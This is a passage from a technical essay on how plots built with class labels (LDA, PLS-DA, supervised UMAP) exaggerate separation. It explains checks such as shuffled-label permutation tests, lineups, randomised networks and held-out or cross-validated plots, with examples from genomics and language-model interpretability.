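w·xᵢ = c·yᵢ + m for every image i,

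where yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, m is the midpoint between the two piles, and c, which must not be zero, is half the distance between them. They credit Ahn and Marron with showing in 2010 that such weights exist once d is at least N − 1.

If c is fixed at 1, each image gives one equation, and the unknowns are the d weights and the midpoint. A system of 100 equations with 785 unknowns has infinitely many solutions, whatever the labels are. The maximal data piling direction is the solution that puts the piles furthest apart for weights of a fixed overall length.

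LDA leads to this piling direction because the within-class variance along it is zero, which makes the ratio that LDA maximises infinite. The less the analyst stabilises the table S, the closer the result comes to piling.

On the static of the running example, the two piles lie about √(2(d − N + 2)/n), or 5.2, original standard deviations apart. That is slightly less than the template's 5.6, but the spread within each class has gone. Fresh static scored with the same weights would scatter around a single centre with a standard deviation of 1, regardless of label. A plot with two perfect columns of dots mostly indicates that the analyst had more features than images, even though it might look like an unusually clean discovery.

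Data piling can also occur in independent test data. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) describes directions along which this happens in the limit where the number of features grows and the number of samples stays fixed. New samples can then be classified perfectly, but only if the classes really differ, and piling among the images used for fitting does not show whether they do.

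### PLS-DA on random tables

The first PLS-DA component is the template, so the table of gaps applies to it. A table of random numbers with 40 rows and 100 columns is about the size of a small chemistry study. If half of its rows are labelled as cases, the formula gives a gap of 3.2 standard deviations, which leaves about two of the 40 samples on the wrong side. PLS-DA then fits a second component to the same labels, and the usual two-component plot almost always shows perfect separation.

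*Random Forest vs PLS on Random Data*, a worked example with published code, is close in size to the running example. It generates 100 samples with 1,000 random features and labels the first 50 as one class and the rest as the other. The PLS-DA plot separates the two classes perfectly, but on samples left out of the fitting, the model's average AUC is 0.42, where guessing gives 0.5. A plot of the first two principal components of the same data shows no separation.

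Principal components stay the same however the analyst assigns the classes, so the averages of two random groups of 50 typically differ by only about 0.2 standard deviations on any one component. Fresh images differ by the same amount on the template by chance.

Ruiz-Perez and colleagues generated random points, labelled them at random, and varied the ratio of samples to features from 2:1 to 1:2, 1:20 and 1:200. The two groups became steadily easier to separate as the share of features grew, and PLS-DA readily found a perfect boundary when there were at least twice as many features as samples. The error rates on left-out samples were 0.53, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48 respectively, so the boundaries were useless for classifying new samples. They add that many data sets in genetics and related fields have even more features per sample than the ones they tested, with perhaps 50 samples and 50,000 genes.

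### Selecting features, then clustering

The table shows small gaps for small d, but those figures hold only if the labels played no part in choosing the features.

Suppose the analyst computes the difference between the class averages for each of 784 pixels of static, then applies the template to only the 30 pixels with the largest differences in either direction. With 50 images per class, the gap is about 2.7 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for 30 pixels chosen blindly. The gap is larger because the selected pixels are the ones where the classes differed most by chance. The finished plot doesn't show that the other 754 pixels were left out.

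Much of the evidence on this mistake comes from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample. Researchers have a reason to select genes before clustering. Simon, Radmacher and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data* (2003) that relatively few genes may distinguish two known classes, so clustering on all the genes will often miss the difference. But selecting the genes that best separate the classes makes the classes appear whether or not they differ.

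Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, simulated data sets of 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes each, with ten profiles arbitrarily labelled Class 1 and ten Class 2. A predictor built from all 20 profiles and tested on the same 20 made no errors in 98.2% of the data sets, and never more than one. When each profile was left out in turn while fitting the predictor, but all 20 had been used to choose the genes, 90.2% of the data sets still gave no errors. When the genes were also chosen afresh without the left-out profile, the median rose to 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would produce.

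Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome and Guidelines*, show the effect on a cluster diagram. They simulated 10,000 genes in 50 patients and randomly labelled half of the patients as responders to a treatment. Clustering on all the genes produced groups unrelated to response. They then kept only the genes that differed between responders and non-responders at a significance level of 0.05 (about 500 are expected by chance), and the patients fell into two clusters that convincingly matched response. The same happened at a level of 0.001, where about ten genes are expected by chance. They found this pattern across 500 simulated data sets.

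The stricter level did not help. A strict threshold greatly reduces the number of false genes, but the few that pass are the most misleading. By the same arithmetic as for the 30 pixels, 500 genes selected at 0.05 put the two groups about 15 standard deviations apart, and ten genes selected at 0.001 still put them about 3.2 apart.

Dupuy and Simon also checked how often this happens in practice by examining in detail 42 studies from 2004 that related gene activity to cancer outcomes. Of the 28 that grouped patients by clustering, 13 had first selected genes by outcome and then presented the match between clusters and outcome as meaningful. In total, 21 of the 42 studies made at least one of three basic errors, including this one. The review is old and covers a single field, so these proportions are weak evidence about current work on image classifiers.

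*Gene expression variation to predict 10-year survival in lymph-node-negative breast cancer* compares 23 tumours from patients who survived for ten years with 23 from patients who died. It selects 51 genes that differ between the groups at a significance level of 0.001, then clusters the same 46 tumours on those genes. One cluster contains only survivors, 19 of them, and the other contains the remaining four survivors and all 23 patients who died. As in the study of smokers' airways, such clusters were to be expected because the genes had been selected for differing between the groups. It would be better evidence that the genes are related to survival if 51 were more than the number expected to pass the threshold by chance, which is about ten for every 10,000 tested.

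### When the effect is small

A plot built from class labels can still be informative. With ten features and 5,000 images per class, noise produces a gap of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to see. If such a plot shows two distinct groups, the classes differ in those features, provided the analyst did not choose the ten from a much larger set.

Features built from labels can also reveal real differences that label-free features miss. Ruiz-Perez and colleagues tested this on 394 samples of vaginal bacteria, sorted by biologists into five community types. They ranked 247 kinds of bacteria by their importance in PLS-DA and in PCA, then compared the rankings with an existing index of how specific each kind is to each community. PLS-DA ranked the most specific bacteria near the top, while PCA ranked the wrong ones first and caught up only when about half of the bacteria had been included.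 The index depends on the community types, which favours PLS-DA, but the advantage is consistent with their simulations of clustered data.

Suppose the true average images of the two classes lie D standard deviations apart, and the noise is independent as before. The gap is then about √(D² + 2d/n) on the images that made the template and about D²/√(D² + 2d/n) on fresh images. The gap on fresh images is less than D because noise has shifted the template away from the best direction.

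Suppose images have 784 pixels and the true difference between classes is D = 3. With 5,000 images per class, the plot shows a gap of 3.1 and the gap in fresh images is 2.9, so the plot is close to the truth. With 50 images per class, the plot shows a gap of 6.4, but the gap in fresh images is 1.4. Noise alone would give a plotted gap of 5.6 with 50 images per class, and few people could tell 5.6 from 6.4 by looking at the dots.

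## Redrawing the picture with shuffled labels

Label shuffling measures how much contrast a procedure produces on a particular set of real images when the labels carry no information about them. The analyst keeps the images, reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure. Each repetition gives a null picture, one made by the same procedure from data or a network known to lack the relation in question. If the real plot looks much like the null pictures, its class contrast is no evidence that the classes differ.

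### The procedure

For the template plot there are five steps:

1. Put the 100 labels in random order and deal them out to the images again, so that there are still 50 As and 50 Bs.
2. Repeat every step that used labels. Here that means new averages, a new template and new scores. An analyst who also used the labels to choose pixels, tune a setting or pick the best of several plots has to repeat that too.
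3. Colour the dots by the shuffled labels and redraw the plot.
4. Measure the separation with a single number, such as the gap between the average A score and the average B score, with the template scaled to length 1.
5. Do all this many times and compare the real gap with the shuffled ones.

The analyst should choose the number in step 4 in advance, because trying several and reporting the most favourable one lets the labels influence the result again.

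On the static of the running example, the real gap is about 5.6 standard deviations, and the shuffled gaps also average 5.6, with a spread of only about 0.14. If the classes differ by D = 3, the real gap is 6.4 but the shuffled gaps stay near 5.6. The real gap is then about five of the shuffled gaps' standard deviations above their average, so the test can detect a difference that a viewer would miss.

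The original plot was coloured by the classifier's decisions, so a full repetition would retrain the classifier on the shuffled labels and colour each null plot by its new decisions. Since a deep network can fit even random labels, those decisions would match the shuffled labels on the training images, and the analyst can skip the retraining and colour by the shuffled labels instead. The analyst should then measure the real plot by its labels as well. Keeping the old classifier's colours would make the real plot seem exceptional even if the images were random noise, because a template built from shuffled labels doesn't separate those colours and every null plot would look like a mixture.

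### From shuffles to a p-value

If the labels have nothing to do with the images, the real labelling is just one more random labelling, and its gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose k of B shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one. Then

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1).

If 12 of 999 shuffles are that extreme, p = 13/1000 = 0.013.

The added 1s count the real labelling among the possible ones. Phipson and Smyth, in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), point out that much published software leaves them out, which makes p-values too small by about 1/B. The result can be exactly zero, which could not happen with a complete list of labellings because the list would include the real one. A zero does the most harm when an analyst tests many plots, since multiplying it by the number of tests still gives zero.

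According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula is exact if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real labelling. With 100 images, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose which 50 get label A, so repeats are very unlikely. With four images per class, there are only 70 possible labellings, and swapping all the As and Bs gives the same gap, so p can never fall below 2/70, or about 0.029.

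The number of shuffles can be small if each one takes a lot of computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is valid for any number of shuffles B, which only limits how small p can get. With twenty shuffles, p can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

### Shuffling too late

The easiest mistake is to shuffle the labels only after building the feature with the real ones. The analyst keeps the template and its 100 scores, repeatedly reassigns the colours at random, and measures the gap each time.

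On static, the real gap is still 5.6, but randomly splitting 100 finished scores gives two groups whose averages typically differ by only about 0.6. The real gap is therefore more than nine standard deviations out, and pure noise gets a p of 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 shuffles.

*Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) observes that a test of this kind needs the labels both to find the direction and to compute the statistic. Shuffling the labels after finding the direction affects only the statistic. The same thing happens if the analyst picks the 30 best pixels with the real labels and then shuffles before clustering. A methods section that mentions "a permutation test with 999 shuffles" could mean that the labels were shuffled before or after the feature was built, so a reader has to check the code.

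### Images that come in groups

Shuffling image by image assumes that the images are independent. Suppose that the 100 images are ten nearly identical photographs of each of ten patients, with five patients per class, and that the patients differ only by static. The real plot then compares five patterns with five others, and the gap is √(2 · 784/5), or 17.7. Shuffling the labels image by image gives each patient a mixture of As and Bs, so the patterns mostly cancel out and the gap falls to about 5.3. The result is a false positive, because the real gap came only from static.

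The analyst should instead shuffle the labels of the ten patients and give all photographs of a patient the same label. There are then 252 possible labellings, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This test is stricter, which is appropriate because the data set contains only ten independent cases.

When groups contain both classes, the labels should instead be shuffled within each group. If some writers press hard and happen to have written mostly eights, the real plot will separate the classes partly by pen pressure. Unrestricted shuffling spreads the heavy writers evenly over both classes, so the null pictures lack this effect. Shuffling within each writer's digits preserves it. In the lecture slides *Data Visualization*, Cook (2015) does the same for the gap between boys' and girls' mathematics scores in different countries, keeping each pupil's country fixed and shuffling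 the labels "boy" and "girl" within it.

### DiProPerm

Wei and colleagues turned the procedure into a formal test for projections, meaning plots of a weighted sum of the features. They call it DiProPerm, after its three steps of direction, projection and permutation. The analyst trains a linear classifier on the labels, projects the samples onto the direction given by its weights, and summarises the separation in one number. The analyst then shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier and computes the number again. On their two identical groups of 50 samples with 1,000 variables, the original number fell near the middle of 100 shuffled ones, so the retrained classifiers separated the shuffled labels about as well as the original had separated the real ones.

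The number compared across shuffles affects what the test detects. Wei and colleagues also compared 50 samples from a bell curve with 50 from a distribution that had the same average but heavier tails. The plain gap between averages was not unusual, but the t-statistic, which divides the gap by the spread within each group, was among the largest of 1,000 shuffles. Both results were correct, because the distributions differed, but not in their averages. Wei and colleagues prove that the plain gap, used with the template direction, remains a valid test of equal averages when the classes differ in spread, provided that the data follow a bell curve and the classes are the same size. The t-statistic does not remain valid under these conditions. An analyst whose caption claims that A images score higher on average should therefore use the plain gap.

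*diproperm* (2020) presents software for the test and tries it on the attributes of two classes of mushrooms. The output shows the real scores next to those from the shuffles with the smallest and largest separation. The two classes overlapped considerably even in the most separated shuffle, and the real separation was 13.2 standard deviations above the shuffled average. That figure is worth reporting alongside p because p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles, however strong the separation is.

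### A real difference in an exaggerated plot

A plot can pass this test and still mislead. The example with D = 3 passes easily, even though its gap would shrink from 6.4 to 1.4 on fresh images. A small p-value means that the images and labels are related, but it doesn't correct the exaggerated gap in the plot.

Passing the test also doesn't show which relation between images and labels the plot depends on. If all the A images came from one scanner and all the B images from another, shuffling would break the link between scanner and label too, so the plot could pass because of the scanners alone.

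Nor is the test evidence about the classifier, which plays no part in computing the gap.

### Picking the real plot out of a lineup

Some pictures, such as a UMAP plot with several islands or a large heatmap, are hard to reduce to a single number. For these, the analyst can make 19 null pictures with shuffled labels, hide the real one among them, and ask someone to pick the one that looks most different. If the labels are unrelated to the images, the chance of picking the real one is 1 in 20. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes this lineup as analogous to an ordinary significance test. The viewer must not have seen the real picture before, which rules out the analyst and anyone who has read the paper it appears in.

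More viewers give a sharper result. If K viewers judge independently and each has a 1/m chance of picking the real plot, the probability that at least x of them do so is

P = Σᵢ₌ₓᴷ C(K, i) (1/m)ⁱ (1 − 1/m)ᴷ⁻ⁱ.

Suppose three of five viewers pick the real plot from a set of 20. The chance of exactly three doing so by guessing is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.00113. Adding the chances of four and five brings the total to about 0.0012, the figure Cook gives.

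Independence is a strong assumption if all five viewers look at the same lineup. Roy Chowdhury (2014), in *Explorations of the lineup protocol for visual inference*, notes that the choice of null plots can make a lineup easier or harder. If one null picture is striking, it will tempt all five viewers. In the extreme case, where their tastes are identical, they all choose the same picture, and the probability that it is the real one is 0.05, not 0.0012. Showing each viewer a lineup with fresh null pictures reduces this problem.

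Li and colleagues advise against using lineups where an adequate numerical test exists, because lineups take more work. But they found ordinary tests too sensitive for checking regression models; the tests often rejected models over departures too small to matter. A lineup detects only what people can see. A numerical test would distinguish the template plot, with its gap of 6.4, from its shuffles, but viewers would probably fail to find it among 19 null pictures with gaps near 5.6. Together, these results would show that the classes differ, but that the procedure produces most of the plot's striking separation even with shuffled labels.

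Viewers who fail to find the real plot may still have seen patterns. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026) point out in *Colour Blinded by the Noise* that noise itself can generate an interesting pattern, so every picture in the lineup may contain one. Their example is a lineup of LDA plots based on gene activity in wasps.

### Wasps and tumours

The wasp data come from a 2010 study of gene activity in the brains of paper wasps. The plot in Cook's slides shows 48 wasps, 12 in each of four roles (foundress, gyne, queen and worker), using data from 40 randomly selected gene probes. LDA finds the two directions that best separate the four groups, which look distinct in the plot.

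With 40 variables and 48 wasps, LDA is close to being able to collapse each group to a single point. Cook hid the wasp plot in a lineup with 19 others made by running LDA on shuffled roles, and concluded that the wasp data were no different from random assignment. Cook attributes the apparent groups to the sparseness of high-dimensional space. In *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations*, Roy Chowdhury, Cook and colleagues (2015) state that the published wasp paper was wrong to find real separation. Amy Toth, who led the wasp study, is a co-author of the 2015 paper.

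The lineup undermines the plot, but it doesn't show that queens and workers have the same brain activity. Forty random probes could easily miss the genes that differ. Readers can redraw the lineup with *Wasp gene expression data*, a dataset in the R package nullabor.

A plot of childhood tumours fared much better. mixOmics' *SRBCT sPLS-DA Case Study (Permuted Labels)* plots four types of small round blue cell tumour using a version of PLS-DA that also selects genes. With the real labels, the four types separate quite well, apart from two that overlap on the second component. The types overlap heavily on all three components when the labels are shuffled.

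The numerical results match the plots. On samples left out of the fitting, the model with real labels correctly classified 84% to 95% of the tumours of each type, while the model with shuffled labels correctly classified 3% to 37%. The choice of genes was also more consistent with the real labels. For the first component, 11 genes each appeared in more than 40% of the repeated fits, compared with one gene after shuffling.

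mixOmics shuffled only once, however, and by the formula above a single shuffle cannot give a p-value below 1/2. It also reused the number of components and genes that had worked best with the real labels, so it didn't repeat every step that used labels. Retuning might have made the shuffled plot somewhat tidier. It is unlikely to have closed such a large gap in recognising new samples, because shuffled labels give the model nothing that carries over to them.

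### Triangles from nonsense categories

Null pictures are also central to a dispute about language models, where the features built from labels describe words instead of images. A language model stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each word in its vocabulary and uses it to calculate how likely that word is to come next. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) took these vectors from Google's Gemma-2B and used a variant of LDA to fit one new vector to each of 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The word lists for these categories serve as the labels.

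They reported that related categories form polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids, with one category at each corner. Mammal, bird and fish, for instance, form a triangle. They also found that the vector for a broad category, such as animal, is at right angles to the vector from it to a narrower category, such as mammal.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". The critics made up five categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects, and got the same kind of shape. They got it again with the real animal categories when they replaced the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones. This is expected because three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, four form a pyramid unless they lie in a plane, and these exceptions practically never happen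 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

Park and colleagues don't seem to have replied directly, but the February 2025 version of their paper contains controls that answer part of the criticism. They fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and scored the remaining 30%, on a scale where members of the category should get 1 and other words 0. The remaining words scored close to 1. When they shuffled the vectors among the words and refitted, the score dropped to about 0. Shuffling also removed the similarity between sibling categories such as bird and mammal.

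At first, the right angles also appeared with the shuffled vectors, so the procedure was producing them. Every mammal word is also on the animal list, and that overlap is enough to create the right angle whatever the words' vectors are. Park and colleagues then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each category, so that the broader list no longer contained all of the narrower one. The right angles remained for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones, where the cosine of the angle was around −0.2 (a right angle has a cosine of 0). Pairing a category with a randomly chosen parent also gave cosines far from 0, so the high number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the result.

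The critics seem to be right about the polytopes, because any three categories would give a triangle. The evidence for category directions and right angles is better, because those results held in controls that could have contradicted them.

### Randomised networks

The critics used two kinds of null. Made-up categories, like shuffled labels, test whether the construction alone produces the pattern, and untrained word vectors test whether the pattern depends on training. For a classifier, the equivalent of the untrained vectors is a randomised network, which has the same architecture as the trained one but random internal numbers.

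An early example involves saliency maps, which display attributions as an image. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the network's parameters are replaced with random numbers. A map that looks the same either way cannot explain what the network learned. Such checks have since become fairly standard. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) compare about 30 reviews of explanation methods and how to evaluate them, and at least two of these reviews treat randomisation as a separate category.

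*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found voxels that seemed to respond. The paper describes a similar test on a randomised version of BERT, a language network, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's internal values correlated weakly with whether a review was positive, though these correlations would probably not survive a correction for the number tested. A probe trained on the internal values also predicted the sentiment of sentences left out of its training better than chance.

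In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. No layer did significantly better than 100 randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. This is probably because the words of a review reveal its sentiment, and enough of that information survives a pass through random layers. Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the problem, because the internal values really are related to the labels, whether or not the model has been trained.

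In the template plot, randomising the classifier would change only the colours. This test matters more if the analyst builds the feature from the classifier's internal values, for example by applying LDA to its last layer. Threes and eights differ in their pixels, so they may well separate in an untrained network too.

A trained network can pass this test. *The Dead Salmons* also describes probes that estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal values of a small language model. Probes on the input word vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the later layers were randomised, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did better than those on the randomised layers by about 25 standard deviations, so training had added geographical information beyond what the input vectors contained.

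## Redrawing the picture with held-out images

A shuffled-label test can show that two classes differ, but it doesn't correct the exaggerated separation in the plot. The analyst can see how far apart the classes really are by building the feature from one set of images and plotting only other images.

### Build, freeze, plot

For the template, the analyst might set aside 25 images of each class and compute both averages from the other 50 images. Before using the held-out images, the analyst would fix the template's 784 numbers, the choice of pixels, the way of rescaling them and the choice among several plots, because the held-out labels could otherwise influence any of these. The analyst would then score the 50 held-out images and plot only those.

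On static, the held-out dots form a single cloud. If the true averages lie D = 3 apart, the formula for fresh images gives a gap of 1.1. A template built from all 100 images would give a gap of 1.4 on fresh images, so setting half of them aside reduces the gap. The plot shows how well this template works, and one built from more images might do better.

The classifier must not have trained on the held-out images either, or its decisions would mostly repeat their labels.

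Holding points out after building the map with all the labels is also a mistake, because each point's own label has already helped to decide its position. Rhodes (2023), in *Supervised Manifold Learning via Random Forest Geometry-Preserving Proximities*, trained simple classifiers on finished two-dimensional maps and tested each on a point left out of its training. For most supervised maps, accuracy was much higher than on the original features, and sometimes nearly perfect. On a data set about cars, supervised UMAP separated the classes perfectly, although the same kind of classifier was right only 89.9% of the time on the original features.

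### When there are too few images to set aside

When data are scarce, the analyst can use cross-validation. The analyst splits the 100 images into ten folds of ten, with five images from each class in every fold. For each fold, the analyst builds a template from the other 90 images and uses it to score the ten left out, so every image is scored by a template it did not influence. With D = 3, the expected gap is just under 1.4, so little is lost. The folds should be balanced because otherwise any cut-off or default value computed from the remaining labels would shift with the labels left out, as in leave-one-out target encoding.

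The ten templates define ten slightly different axes. Scaling each template to length 1 makes the scores roughly comparable, but methods with two or more axes need more care. LDA on three classes, for example, may put class A on the right in one fold and on the left in the next, because flipping an axis gives an equally good solution. Two axes of similar strength can also swap or mix. If the analyst overlays the folds as they are, a real group can appear scattered across the plot.

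Maindonald and Burden (2005), in *Selection bias in plots of microarray or other data*, align the folds by using the images that built each one. Let G be a table of reference scores, for instance from an analysis of all the images, and let Gᵢ be its rows for the images used to build fold i. Let Zᵢ be the scores that fold i's own axes give those same images. The method finds the table of numbers Mᵢ that minimises

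‖Gᵢ − ZᵢMᵢ‖²,

the sum of squared differences between the two sets of scores. It then multiplies the scores of the left-out images by the same Mᵢ. The left-out images thus undergo whatever turning, flipping and stretching brought the other images into line. The reference scores may depend on the left-out labels, so a trace of label information can return this way, but Mᵢ has only four numbers in a plot with two axes.

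Maindonald and Burden tried this on random numbers for 24 imaginary tissue samples and 4,190 genes. They assigned the samples to four groups, selected the nine genes that best separated them, and ran a discriminant analysis. The ordinary plot showed clear groups. When they reselected the genes in every fold and plotted the aligned scores of the left-out samples, the groups disappeared. Real leukaemia data of the same size also showed very little separation with this method, though the ordinary analysis had suggested 96% accuracy. A second leukaemia data set still showed a clear division, so the method doesn't always remove the separation. Maindonald and Burden acknowledge that the alignment adds some noise to the positions.

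Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, instead align the loadings, the numbers that relate each component to the original variables. They rotate each fold's loadings towards those of a model built on all the data, then apply the matching counter-rotation to the left-out scores. They found that rotating at all mattered much more than whether the rotation kept the axes at right angles, which made little difference.

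Cross-validation also plots the results of ten models, while the analyst usually wants to publish one. Kucheryavskiy, Rodionova and Pomerantsev (2023), in *Procrustes cross-validation of multivariate regression models*, avoid this problem by creating an artificial data set that can be plotted with the overall model. For PLS with two classes, their method multiplies a left-out image's score on each component by cₖ/c, where cₖ is that component's weight in the fold's prediction and c is its weight in the overall model's prediction. The overall model then makes the same prediction for the artificial image as the fold's model made for the real one. Ratios that stay close to 1 mean that the folds agree with the overall model, and erratic ratios can indicate an unstable component or an uneven data set.

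None of this works well for UMAP, because its maps can differ between runs in ways that rotation can't correct, so a single split is safer.

### Bevilacqua and Bro's score plots

Bevilacqua and Bro compared ordinary, cross-validated and held-out plots of the same models. They first simulated 2,000 samples with 360 variables. Only ten of the variables carried information about class, and most of the variation was unrelated to it. They built their models on 40 samples and kept the other 1,960 for testing.

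The PLS-DA plot of the 40 samples used to build the model seemed to show perfect separation. OPLS-DA, a variant that gathers all the class-related variation into the first component, gave an even cleaner plot. However, the two groups overlapped heavily in the plot of the 1,960 test samples. The cross-validated plot, which needed only the original 40 samples, showed much the same overlap. OPLS-DA predicts exactly as well as PLS-DA, so its cleaner plot did not mean the model was better.

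Bevilacqua and Bro then used 838 blood samples from women who were healthy at the time, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within five years. Each sample had 200 measurements, taken from the peaks of its nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum. The two researchers built models with six components on 240 samples, 120 from each group, and tested them on the rest. The first two PLS-DA components did not clearly separate the samples used to build the models, but OPLS-DA separated them almost perfectly. That separation did not appear in the cross-validated or test plots.

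Bevilacqua and Bro deliberately built their cancer model on few samples to cause overfitting, so the result does not count against the original study. The original model was built on many more samples and showed no overfitting. Bevilacqua and Bro repeated the random split 500 times, as they did the simulation, to check that the result did not depend on one particular split.

Their rule for readers compares two numbers. R² measures how well the model fits the samples that built it:

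R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a sample's label written as a number, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average label. Q² is the same quantity for samples left out of the building, and it can be negative. If R² is much larger than Q², the ordinary score plot can be grossly misleading. Bevilacqua and Bro suggest that journals should generally reject papers with such plots unless the two numbers are of comparable size. They don't say how close is close enough. The rule also concerns only exaggeration: a model with an R² and Q² of 0.1 passes it, but its plot will show very little.

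*Assessment of PLSDA cross validation* (2008) had gone further and advised against using PLS-DA score plots to infer class differences. Bevilacqua and Bro think cross-validated scores solve the problem completely. That seems slightly too optimistic given Cardini and Polly's *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots* (2020). They studied a method that draws its axes through the group averages; with two groups, its only axis is the analyst's template. They simulated three groups of 40 with no real differences and up to 720 variables. At 720 independent variables the ordinary plot separated the groups completely, consistent with the gap of 6 standard deviations that the formula for noise gives. The cross-validated plots showed overlapping groups however many variables there were.

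But cross-validation did not fully restore the arrangement of the groups. When Cardini and Polly placed the true averages of three groups at equal distances along a straight line, the ordinary plot bent the line badly and the cross-validated plot bent it somewhat. The distortion grew with the number of variables and was worse when the variables were correlated, as pixels are. A cross-validated plot is therefore better evidence that two groups are separate than that one group lies between two others.

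They also ran a significance test on the finished scores to measure how much inflation remained, knowing that this test shuffled the labels too late. With no real differences, the test should have given a significant result 5% of the time. It almost always gave one on ordinary scores from 60 or more variables, and did so about 15% to 25% of the time on cross-validated scores. An analyst who wants a p-value for a cross-validated plot should therefore repeat all the folds after each shuffle, or test the original variables, as Cardini and Polly recommend. Thioulouse, in *loocv.between*, documents an R function that computes cross-validated coordinates for this method, along with a "spuriousness index" based on how much the groups overlap.

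### What supervised maps show on new images

The case for supervised plots is that labels can help find real structure, as they did with the vaginal bacteria. To illustrate this, Rhodes, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration*, added 1,000 noise variables to the four real measurements in a classic data set of 150 iris flowers from three species. Three label-free methods, including PCA, then showed a single featureless cloud.

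Their own method, RF-PHATE, trains many decision trees on random subsets of the flowers. It measures the similarity of two flowers by how often they end up in the same branch of trees that trained on neither of them. Its map set one species apart and showed the other two overlapping, which agrees with the original measurements. PLS-DA separated all three species and so hid the overlap. Another supervised method shrank each species to a single point. Using labels helped all these maps show real structure, but the last two also showed separation that the flowers don't have.

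Rhodes and colleagues could tell which map to believe because they had the original data without the added noise. An analyst normally doesn't have such data and needs new images to decide. RF-PHATE originally had no function for placing unseen data. In *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning*, Aumon, Ni and colleagues (2025) added a neural network that places new points without using their labels.

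Supervised UMAP can already place held-out images on a map built from training images. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting two-dimensional maps to the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST, placing the 10,000 test images on them, and guessing each test image's class from its nearest neighbours among the training images. They did the same with simulated data in which only ten of 500 features affected which of two classes a sample belonged to, using 500 samples to build the map and 500 to test it. The table gives the percentage of wrong guesses, averaged over 100 data sets for the simulation.

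| Method | Fashion-MNIST, building images | Fashion-MNIST, new images | Simulation, building samples | Simulation, new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, no map | 8.0 | 14.6 | 22.3 | 45.1 |
| Supervised UMAP | 1.8 | 16.2 | 3.3 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary UMAP | 14.5 | 24.7 | 24.3 | 49.0 |
| Sliced inverse regression | 29.2 | 49.8 | 8.7 | 35.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the supervised map separates the classes far too cleanly for the images used to build it, with an error rate of 1.8% that rises to 16.2% on new images. Labels don't explain all of this rise, since ordinary UMAP also gets worse on new images, probably because each image used to build the map counts among its own neighbours. On new images, the supervised map is much better than the ordinary one and nearly as good as the raw pixels. A separate implementation, uwot, gave similar results when the 15 nearest neighbours voted,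 with errors of 16% for supervised UMAP, 23% for ordinary UMAP and 16% for raw pixels.

In the simulation, supervised UMAP looked almost as convincing on the samples used to build the plot, with an error rate of 3.3%. On new samples its error rate was 44.7%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing. A viewer who saw only the two plots of the original samples would have little reason to trust one more than the other. Sliced inverse regression, which also uses labels, did best on the new samples and beat the original features by more than nine percentage points. It suits this simulation because the class depends on a weighted sum of features, but it did badly on the clothing images.

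These results support using labels to build a plot, as long as the published plot shows new images added without their labels, as in the umap-learn tutorial.

### Crops of one photograph

A held-out image is of little use if a near copy of it helped to build the feature. In the earlier example, ten patients differ only by static, and each has ten nearly identical photographs. If the analyst holds out half of every patient's photographs, the held-out plot still shows a gap of about 17.7 standard deviations, the same as the building plot. If the analyst instead holds out whole patients, the expected gap is zero, but with only two held-out patients per class, chance typically moves the gap by about one standard deviation, so the plot is weak evidence for or against a real difference between the classes.

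Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, measured how much such overlap matters for classifiers of cervical cells. Public data sets often contain many small crops of single cells, cut from far fewer microscope images. Crops from the same image share its staining, lighting and focus. If an analyst puts each crop in the test set with probability q, a test crop from an image with k crops has at least one sibling in the training set with probability

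1 − qᵏ⁻¹.

If four crops come from the same source and 20% of crops are randomly assigned to the test set, a test crop has a 99.2% chance of having at least one sibling from that source in the training set. In SIPaKMeD, which has 4,049 crops from 966 microscope fields, 92.6% of test crops had a training sibling under the usual random split. In CRIC, which has 11,534 crops from 400 slides, almost all of them did.

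Ghosh and colleagues preregistered their plan and trained networks under two kinds of split. One divided individual crops at random, and the other kept all crops from the same field or slide together. On SIPaKMeD, with twelve network designs and twenty repetitions, accuracy was 97.14% under the random split and 96.18% under the grouped one. This gap of 0.97 points (before rounding) means that the random split hid about a quarter of the errors. On CRIC, accuracy fell from 90.48% to 78.40%, a gap of 12.08 points.

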